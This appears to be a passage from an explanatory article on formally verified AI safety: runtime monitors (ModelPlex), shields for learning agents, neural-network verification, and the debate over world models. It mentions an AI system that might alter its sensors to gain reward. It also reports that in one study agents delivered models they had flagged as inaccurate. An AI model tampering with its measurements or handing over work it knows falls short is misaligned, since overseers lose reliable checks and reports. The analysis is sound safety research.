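ACAS X's designers considered many of these counterexamples false alarms. The proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but the system often gives mild advice early in an encounter and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues then proved another theorem, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

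Some of the counterexamples were serious. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who complies levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet.

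A major cause was that the table's estimates of when the aircraft would meet were inaccurate, and the developers began to improve them. The developers had also found this kind of behavior in simulations, but the proof let the researchers check every stored state and gave the developers many difficult cases for stress tests.

### What the theorem does not cover

The guarantee depends on assumptions about everyone and everything involved:

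| | Assumed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | complies within a set delay, typically 5 seconds, and with at least a set acceleration | a pilot who ignores the advisory or reacts later |
| Own aircraft | flies straight when seen from above | turns |
| Intruder | keeps the same speed and direction, including vertically | turns, climbs, or a collision avoidance system of its own |
| Sensors | exact positions and speeds | measurement errors |
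| Advice | the scores stored in the table | values between entries, corrections made in flight, and several intruders |

The assumption about the pilot can fail in practice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxed the assumption about the intruder by modeling the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

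Checking the advice at each table entry does not verify the advice between entries, because in flight ACAS X averages the scores of nearby entries. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one entry and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "maintain" scores 6 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so "maintain" scores highest, although it is not the best choice at either entry.

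### Testing whether the model still fits

A proof that assumes an intruder flies straight applies to a real encounter only while the intruder does. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a runtime monitor from a proved model, which triggers a fallback action when a step doesn't fit the model.

Their main example is a water tank that must never hold more than m liters. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f to a value between −1 and 1 liters per second, where a negative value drains the tank. If the tank holds x liters, the model allows a flow of at most (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

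An alarm that goes off when x exceeds m would be too late. ModelPlex instead takes two successive observations and determines whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. A theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic before the system starts running. With f⁺ and x⁺ for the new flow and amount, and t for the time since the last decision, the monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
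x⁺ = x + f⁺ · t
0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

If every step so far has passed, the safety proof applies to the run so far.

Suppose a 100-liter tank holds 97 liters and the controller makes a decision every 5 seconds. The largest flow allowed is 3/5 = 0.6 liters per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor rejects the request before the valve moves. If it requests 0.5, the monitor allows it, and after 4 seconds the tank should hold 97 + 0.5 · 4 = 99 liters. If the sensor reads 99.5 instead, the fallback takes over because the reading is inconsistent with the model, even though the tank hasn't overflowed.

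The monitor's check doesn't depend on whether the cause is a leaking valve, rain or a faulty sensor. Unlike a list of known risks, it can therefore detect effects that nobody thought to model, as long as they change something the monitor measures.

But the fallback also has to work. If rain is adding 0.125 liters per second, closing the valve isn't enough, and the tank will overflow 4 seconds later. Draining at full rate works unless more than 1 liter per second is coming in from elsewhere. However, engineers proved the fallback safe in the same model that has just turned out to be wrong.

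Mitsch and Platzer address this by assuming a limit on how far reality can depart from the model and adding a look-ahead check. If unexplained inflow can reach 0.2 liters per second, the controller may request at most 0.4, and the monitor would have rejected a request for 0.5 from the start. They state that no safety guarantee is possible if the deviation has no limit.

A practical monitor also has to tolerate some sensor error and clock drift, or it will trigger the fallback too often. Wider tolerances reduce false alarms, but the controller must then stay further from the limit.

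Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors from earlier models of cruise control, train control and ground robots. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar check for ACAS X that would replace any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one where possible. The monitor and controller also run as software, which can contain mistakes. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes work on turning proved models into verified controller programs, and on a verified program that checks KeYmaera X proofs.

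### Constraining a learning agent

A monitor of this kind doesn't depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so the controller can be a program that learns. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer introduced Justified Speculative Control for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent can try any action that the proved model allows, so it stays safe during training as long as the model matches the environment. If its observations stop matching the model, the agent gives up its usual goal and tries to return to conditions that the model covers, but the proof doesn't guarantee its safety on the way back.

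A train shows how much freedom this leaves. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use one that must stop before a given point on the track. With speed v, maximum acceleration A, braking rate B and decisions every T seconds, the learning agent may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ distance left

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating until the next decision, and the last is the distance needed to brake afterward. At 20 meters per second, with A and B both 1 meter per second squared and T one second, the total is 241 meters. The agent may therefore accelerate with 300 meters left, but with 230 meters left the monitor overrides it and brakes. Within these limits, the agent can learn to save energy or make the ride more comfortable.

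The rule makes the train unsafe if the value of B is too optimistic and slow if it is too cautious. Feng and colleagues therefore start with cautious bounds on unknown quantities, such as how the train responds to commands, and tighten them as measurements arrive. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic.

### Proving a neural network safe in advance

Instead of overriding a neural network's bad decisions, engineers can try to prove that it never makes any. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from the same kind of monitor formula. A verification tool tries to show that

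state is in the invariant → network's action passes the monitor

for every possible input. If this succeeds, the network inherits the safety proof, with no time limit.

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that other researchers had proposed for ACAS X, with a separate network for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, they proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks were unsafe. In one case, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When intruders could climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

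Unlike the comparison with the ACAS X table, these proofs cover every value in the input range, including those between grid points. The proofs also showed that a neural network trained to steer an airship was unsafe in large parts of its input space, even though it did very well on average, because it could fail in unlikely gusts.

The largest networks they verified had 270 artificial neurons, far fewer than a language model has. A runtime monitor avoids this limit because it checks only the chosen action, however large the network is. Researchers still build on both approaches. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, calls the work behind VerSAILLE particularly relevant. It also points out that verifying a network on its own can't show that the system it controls stays safe over time.

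### Which actions a monitor can make safe

A monitor can respond only to a mismatch it can observe. If the water tank were filling with contaminated water, every check would still pass, because the model has no variable for contamination. The monitor also needs its inputs described in the model's terms, such as positions and speeds. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a major drawback of methods like Fulton and Platzer's is that people have to design these descriptions by hand. An agent that sees only camera images therefore needs a reliable way to translate them into those terms. The AI system must also be unable to influence the sensors, or its search for high scores might lead it to change the readings without fixing the real problem.

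Timing matters too. Suppose the rails are wet and the train's brakes achieve only 0.8 meters per second squared. The train is doing 20 meters per second with 230 meters left, and the monitor makes it brake. In the model it stops after 200 meters. A second later its speed is 19.2 instead of 19, so the monitor detects the mismatch almost at once. But the brakes are already fully on, and on wet rails the train needs 250 meters. It passes the stopping point by 20 meters. A monitor helps only if

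time to notice + time for the fallback to work < time until harm

and here the fallback needed more room than the train had left.

Finally, a safe fallback has to exist. An airliner can't stop and wait as a train usually can, and in more than 10 billion of the ACAS X states no advisory was provably safe. The best protection is to avoid entering such states. In the model, the train's rule avoids them by allowing acceleration only if braking will still be enough afterward.

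AI systems that control machines can meet these conditions if a few measurements describe the situation and stopping is safe, as is likely for warehouse robots and battery chargers. Some software tasks also qualify. If an AI agent edits a copy of a database, a monitor can inspect the copy before anyone uses it, and the fallback is to delete the copy.

The conditions fail for actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone. If an AI agent emails a company's customer list to a stranger, a monitor may notice within a second, but no fallback can get the information back. Only a check before the action could have prevented the leak, and that check relies on the model being right about what the action will do.

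Slow-acting harm is a problem even when each action is small. Suppose a drug damages the kidneys, but tests don't reveal the damage until three days after the dose. An AI system that gives a dose every day will have given two more by then, and stopping the drug may not repair the damage.

Developers can sometimes change an action so that a monitor becomes useful. They can hold outgoing email for an hour, install an update on one percent of machines first, or wait for test results before allowing the next dose. Each change limits how much the system can do before feedback arrives, but also slows the system down. If the harm takes years to appear, waiting is rarely practical, so safety depends on whether the model was right.

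## The dispute over scale and openness

Engineers can model a train or a water tank with only a few variables, and they can list most of what affects it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees for AI systems that deal with patients, markets and the public. Critics doubt that anyone can model people and markets well enough for a proof to provide much assurance.

Part of their doubt is about scale, the number of parts a model needs, and the rest is about openness, the degree to which people, institutions and other influences not listed in the model can affect the outcome. A machine with 1,000 parts, each connected to four others, has 2,000 connections, and engineers can test them. If any part could affect any other, they would have to consider 499,500 pairs. Engineers keep the number low by deciding which parts interact, which nobody has done for a city or a market.

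### How large existing models are

Models of single products are fairly small. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) mention a product model of several hundred equations, and say its parts are hard to find if it is written as a plain list. The model of the industrial robot in the first section had 5,963 unknowns, and Modelica's designers aim for models with more than a hundred thousand equations. Companies may have larger models that they haven't published, since industrial models are generally proprietary (Wang, 2026, *Beyond Executable Models*).

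Of the cases so far, only verified software provides firm figures for effort. The seL4 operating-system core took 13 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take 1,300 person-years. But a count of lines or equations overstates the work when parts repeat. A model of 1,000 identical batteries needs only one verified battery and a theorem about how batteries combine. Money, composition and automation can all help with scale, but it is less clear that they help with openness.

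### Moving the problem into the world model

The critics' most basic point is that proofs are about symbols. Verified flight software may be free of bugs, but that doesn't prove that the spacecraft will land. The critics add that engineers' models of bridges and aircraft give estimates rather than guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue the opposite. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. That is a sixtyfold improvement, though the new rate is still an estimate. The two sides are closer here than they seem, because the definition of guaranteed-safe AI accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm. A bound of 0.4 percent would qualify if someone could justify it.

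In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection more pointedly. He maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and he likes formal verification as one method among several. But he says that if you combine a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

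Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Threat modeling does rely on such beliefs, since a list of threats can omit one. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This is less convincing, because developers can sometimes choose an easier specification. To keep an AI system off the internet, they need a good model of its network connections and of the people who have access to them, but not of the internet itself.

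Moving the problem is useful if the new problem is easier. In the capacitor circuit, the original question was whether the voltage stays below 25 volts for every pattern of input. The proof reduces this to a few questions about the hardware, such as whether the circuit contains a coil of more than 2.5 henries, which an engineer with a meter can answer in a minute. Suppose instead that an AI system advises a finance ministry, and a proof shows that its advice is safe if the model includes every way banks might respond. Checking that condition is about as hard as judging the advice without a proof.

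Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification tools can't handle a neural network with even a few billion parameters. This objection is fair for proofs about the network itself, but it doesn't apply to proofs about a single proposed action, which Dalrymple and colleagues also allow.

### Harmless DNA and harmless programs

Both sides often use the example of DNA synthesizers, machines that build DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both coauthors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had earlier proposed that such machines prove their output safe. Hatfield-Dodds calls this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Other critics think such a proof would require simulating a whole body over several years.

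Defenders reply that the critics have picked the hardest version of the question. A synthesizer could come with a proof that it can't make certain listed pathogens. That proof would concern only the machine's inputs and outputs, so it would require no model of the body. Defenders are right that people could prove this soon, but the proof would cover only the listed pathogens. Proving that a new sequence harms nobody would still require a model of how it affects the body.

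Software has the same problem, even though it can in principle be known completely. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database, and the series triggers an undiscovered bug. Engineers can prove that the program meets its specification, but to prove that it never damages other systems, they would need a model of every system it might contact, including the bugs nobody has found.

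Some defenders would instead prove that no sequence of requests, from any sender, can break the database. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity follows similar reasoning. Verifying a single system is much more manageable, but it only guarantees that the system is protected from any AI, not that a particular AI will be safe in everything else it does.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on the state of the software. The argument doesn't apply to specifications like "below 25 volts", which are precise but cover only one kind of harm.

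### Known laws and missing data

Critics also say that biology and chemistry lack the complete rules that a proof needs, and defenders answer that physics has them. Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to believe that the best current theories in physics are completely accurate in some domains, and that the parts physicists don't understand, such as quantum gravity, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems.

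We can know the laws of physics and still be unable to calculate with them. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a bacterial cell with a stripped-down genome, and even that required approximations far above the level of fundamental physics. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, nearly all of them more complicated than this one.

But a proof doesn't always require a simulation. A mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k keeps its total energy

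E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed and x its distance from the center. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). That bound takes one line to prove and holds forever. The proof that the capacitor stays below 24 volts works in much the same way, without following any particular run.

Defenders conclude that people should design systems so that proofs like this exist. This is good advice for a new machine, but it doesn't help with bodies and crowds, which nobody designed and which have no known quantity that keeps them within safe limits.

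The last objection concerns data about the starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a 1.4-petabyte map of a cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. A map of the entire brain at that resolution would take more than a zettabyte (a billion terabytes).

A verifier doesn't need an exact starting state, because it can work with a range. Whether that is enough depends on whether the range grows. For many systems, a small initial uncertainty δ₀ changes roughly as

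δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

In the capacitor circuit, λ is −10 per second. If engineers know the starting voltage only to within 5 volts, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.03 volts after half a second. If λ is positive, the uncertainty grows. If errors double every day, for example, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 days, and predicting ten days further takes data about 1,000 times as accurate. The critics are right about systems in which errors grow, but rough data is enough for systems in which errors shrink.

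### Allowing for whatever people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modeling people with the nondeterminism described in the first section, in which the verifier checks every behavior in a set. They remark that a readable and highly accurate model of human behavior would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They would combine the weaker, nondeterministic models of people with strong models of machines.

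This works well when a machine can limit the effects of whatever people do. Hospitals use pumps that let patients give themselves a painkiller by pressing a button. Suppose the pump delivers 1 milligram per press and then ignores the button for 10 minutes. It can't deliver more than 7 milligrams in any hour, however often the patient presses, and we can prove this without modeling the patient's psychology. The limit still holds if a visitor presses the button for a sleeping patient. But the dose may then be dangerous, since the limit is safe partly because drowsy patients stop pressing.

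The same method can become useless. Suppose an AI system decides how much of a bank's money to lend. The bank has 1,000 depositors with $10,000 each, or $10 million in all, and it needs ten days to turn loans back into cash. The specification is that every depositor can withdraw at any time.

If the model allows each depositor to withdraw everything on any day, the only safe policy is to keep all $10 million in cash. This policy is provably safe, but the bank can't lend. If the model assumes that at most 3 percent of the deposits leave per day, the bank has to cover 30 percent over ten days, so it can lend $7 million, but the guarantee holds only if withdrawals stay within that 3 percent limit.

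That figure seems justified if depositors act independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing on a given day, the chance that 30 or more withdraw on the same day is less than one in a million. But in a panic, which is when the specification matters most, their choices are not independent, because depositors withdraw in response to other withdrawals.

The AI system's own choices make this worse. Depositors who hear that the bank has lent out 70 percent of their money may become more nervous, so 3 percent might have been a safe limit under the old policy but not under the new one. The formal definition of a world model can represent this, since it allows the set of possible behaviors to depend on the state and the action, but someone has to know how it depends on them.

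Institutions can narrow the set of possible behaviors. A bank can require notice for large withdrawals, which replaces a guess about customers' behavior with a rule that its software enforces. Society already uses many such restrictions, including speed limiters and waiting periods. They make people easier to model by limiting what they can do, and a proof doesn't account for that loss of freedom.

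A useful set is hardest to find when an AI system's output is advice or argument, because a reader could respond to almost any message by doing something harmful. If the model allows every response, the verifier has to reject nearly everything, but excluding the harmful responses would assume what the proof was supposed to establish. Developers could assign probabilities to the responses instead, but they would need data on how people respond to messages the AI system hasn't written yet.

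So nondeterminism allows useful action if the machine or an enforced rule limits the effects of people's choices. It helps much less with systems that act mainly through people's decisions.

### What a dangerous plan implies

Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably. If it can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

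This is a reasonable reply to someone who says that good models are impossible in principle. It is weaker as a reason to expect a model that a verifier can use, because an attacker and a verifier need different things:

attacker: there is a plan that works
verifier: every plan that passes the check is safe

A burglar has to understand one window. To prove a house secure, its owner has to understand all of them.

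An attacker can also correct mistakes along the way, just as a person can cross a busy city reliably without predicting the traffic, by looking at each corner. The attacker's knowledge may be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues would rank this as a level 1 model, a black box, and they don't consider such models enough for a strong guarantee.

Part of the argument holds, because an AI system that plans reliably must be able to tell, to some extent, which of its predictions it can rely on. If developers could extract that information in a readable form, the verifier could restrict the system to plans whose outcomes it predicts well. But developers would have to be sure that the system was reporting honestly, and if they trusted it that much, they would have less need for the guarantee.

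### How quickly a guarantee runs out

Defenders also say a world model should include its own uncertainty. The simplest way to do this is with the bound from the first section, (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each of n steps. For a day of one-second steps, n is 86,400.

| Time covered | ε of one in a million | ε of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 99.9996% |
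| 1 day | 92% | 99.99% |
| 30 days | 7% | 99.7% |
| 1 year | practically zero | 97% |

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of error per second, the guaranteed probability that no error has occurred falls to about 7 percent after a month. Combining models makes it fall faster. If a model has 1,000 submodels and each goes wrong independently at that rate, the probability falls to 55 percent after ten minutes.

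These figures are lower bounds, and the actual chance of avoiding harm may be higher because many errors do no harm. They also assume that ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the lower bound is 1 − nε. For thirty days at one in a million, that is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Some errors don't accumulate like this. Leaving a coil out of a circuit model is a single mistake, made at the start. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a mistake and no other source of error, the guarantee is 99 percent whether it covers a second or a year. But new errors keep appearing when the world changes, for example when people learn, companies update their software or a new law takes effect. That makes time a bigger problem for open systems than for closed ones.

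Measuring ε is the slowest part. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below some value, testers need about 3/ε steps without an error. For an ε of one in a million, that takes 35 days. A 99 percent guarantee for a whole year requires an ε of about one in three billion, which takes about 300 years of observation to show. A hundred copies of the system could provide that in three years, if they met the same range of conditions as the real one and didn't all share an unnoticed fault. An ε measured on ordinary actions may also be far below the true value for the actions a planner selects.

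Developers can avoid long horizons by issuing short guarantees and renewing them. A proof that covers one hour is enough if, at the end of the hour, people can check the model against new data and stop the system safely. As in the previous section, stopping has to be possible and the harm has to show up within the hour.

### Engineering models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models could write the world models, and named predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. Critics expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would give major help with the rest only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Researchers have since tested language models on both Modelica and SysML v2, and their results depend heavily on how they define success.

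The easiest standard to meet is that a tool accepts the text. In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), two models were initially compared on writing basic logic blocks for building controls. Every block Claude Sonnet 4 wrote compiled, while GPT-4o consistently failed without examples. In the SysML v2 experiment by LaVoie and colleagues, the conformance checker accepted 51 percent of the first attempts and, after corrections, all 604 final versions. But passing the checker doesn't show that a model describes the right system, and the study didn't test this.

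Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements*, had tried to measure meaning on the same 151 tasks. They used GPT-4.1 to split each system model into small claims, such as that a vehicle has a certain attribute, and to compare these with the claims in a reference model written by people. The best of 17 language models scored 62 percent on a measure that combines correctness and completeness. Today's language models would probably do better than those older ones. The tasks were short, with reference models averaging 41 lines.

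A stricter standard is that the model runs. Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, asked agents for code that turns a description of pumps, pipes and tanks into a simulation. The agents could repair their code until it passed a check, which tested only whether it ran. With the better of two language models, 92 percent of the pieces of Modelica code ran on a first attempt, and the assembled models could be simulated. The researchers then compared the results with a reference simulation, counting a component as correct if its average error was within 5 percent of the reference's range. No component met this standard in any attempt.

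Wang shows the same gap with newer language models. Agents succeeded in 124 to 131 of 132 repair tasks, in which they had to fix a faulty Modelica model so that it compiled and simulated. They succeeded in only 26 to 35 of 50 other tasks, in which they had to write a model from a description and the model also had to behave as required in hidden tests.

Better organization helped Claude Sonnet 5 avoid submitting models that ran but behaved wrongly. On the 38 hardest writing tasks, it submitted 21 such models in a standard coding setup and four in Wang's own setup, which keeps a list of requirements and records which version of the model each simulation belongs to. Wang ran each task only once per setup, so the exact numbers could change on a rerun.

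### A good fit to a machine that creates energy

Frochte and Schmidt came closest to what a world model needs, because their agents had to match data. They treated each agent like an engineering firm, giving it a description of a device and noisy measurements, and requiring it to deliver a Modelica model built from standard components. The devices were a real switching magnet and four simulated ones, ranging from a mass on a spring to a battery-powered drive.

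A model passed on the simulated devices if its typical error on each measured quantity was at most √2 times the measurement noise. If the noise has size σ and the model's own error has size b, the two combine to √(σ² + b²), so a model passes if its own error is no larger than the noise. Two of the 16 combinations of language model and software, using Claude Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol, solved all four tasks in every repetition. So critics who expected no major help before superintelligence were too pessimistic, at least about small physical systems.

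One model that passed was physically impossible. In an electric motor, the same constant k relates speed to voltage and current to torque. A small language model had fitted k separately for each relation and got 0.614 for one and 1.158 for the other, so its motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

The data couldn't reveal this. The current i in the motor follows

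L · di/dt = U − R·i − k₁·ω

where U is the battery voltage, L the inductance, R the resistance, ω the speed and k₁ the first constant. Multiplying L, U, R and k₁ by the same number leaves i and ω unchanged, and those determined everything the sensors measured. The agent had settled on values about 1.87 times too small. A proof about the energy taken from the battery would therefore have come out almost half too low, even though the model agreed with every measurement.

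Frochte and Schmidt caught the error by checking whether power in equaled power out. It was the only such failure among 68 models with a motor. The check is easy to run, but they thought to add it only after seeing a model that had passed the earlier checks.

The same drive's losses were also ambiguous, and some agents modeled them as friction that grows with speed, others as constant friction. Both versions passed the test. In simulations, they differed enough to fail it only under a load that nearly stopped the drive. A safety proof about a stalled drive could therefore succeed or fail depending on which version the verifier received.

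The agents often failed to act on evidence they already had. In 40 of the 48 runs that followed the building rules but failed on accuracy, the model was too inaccurate even on the data the agent had used to fit it. In 23 of those 40, the agent reported an excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered it anyway. When the researchers repeated some of the hardest cases and stated the required accuracy, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of the nine runs in which it was not stated.

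### What AI doesn't make cheap

AI is much further along in proof. By late 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with proofs that computers could check. A verifier for a large world model may therefore be easier to build than critics expected in 2024. AI is further along in proof partly because an AI system can use a proof checker to find out reliably, within seconds, whether a step is valid. No such program exists for checking whether a model is true. A simulator accepts the motor that creates energy, and measurements rule out only the errors that affect what someone measured.

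The right kind of measurements therefore remain scarce. For the magnet, Frochte and Schmidt could compare the coil, the spring and the moving mass with known values, but they had no measurements of the air gaps and magnetic flux leakage paths, which matter more for whether the model describes that particular magnet. AI can help choose experiments and may run many of them faster, but it can't shorten a drug trial that has to wait years for side effects or repeat a financial crisis under controlled conditions.

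Validation is limited in the same way. AI could write a new model of the western American grid in a day, but engineers would still have to wait for recordings of real disturbances to test it. If an AI system rewrites the model every week, most of the evidence will be about versions it has already replaced.

Human audit is also scarce. The person who built the magnet read seven of the delivered models. Two of them behaved so similarly that the builder couldn't tell them apart by their results. It took expert knowledge of the device to find that only one of the two used dimensions close to the magnet's real ones and could be adapted to a new design.

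Such reading doesn't scale well. If an expert needs five minutes per equation, a model with 100,000 equations takes more than 8,000 hours to read, or between four and five years of full-time work. If AI changes 1 percent of the equations every day, ten experts have to work full time to keep up. Checking a sample is faster but proves less. If 300 equations chosen at random are all correct, auditors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total are wrong, but the model could still contain almost 1,000 wrong equations.

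AI systems could do much of the auditing, since they can already write checks such as the power balance and don't get tired. But several of them can make the same mistake, so an auditor who takes their agreement as confirmation may accept a wrong answer. On one of Frochte and Schmidt's tasks, eight runs with language models from four companies all put the mass of a sled about 2.5 percent too low, and two of the answers agreed to four digits. All eight had filled the gaps between the recorded input values with straight lines, which slightly delayed every sudden change in the force.
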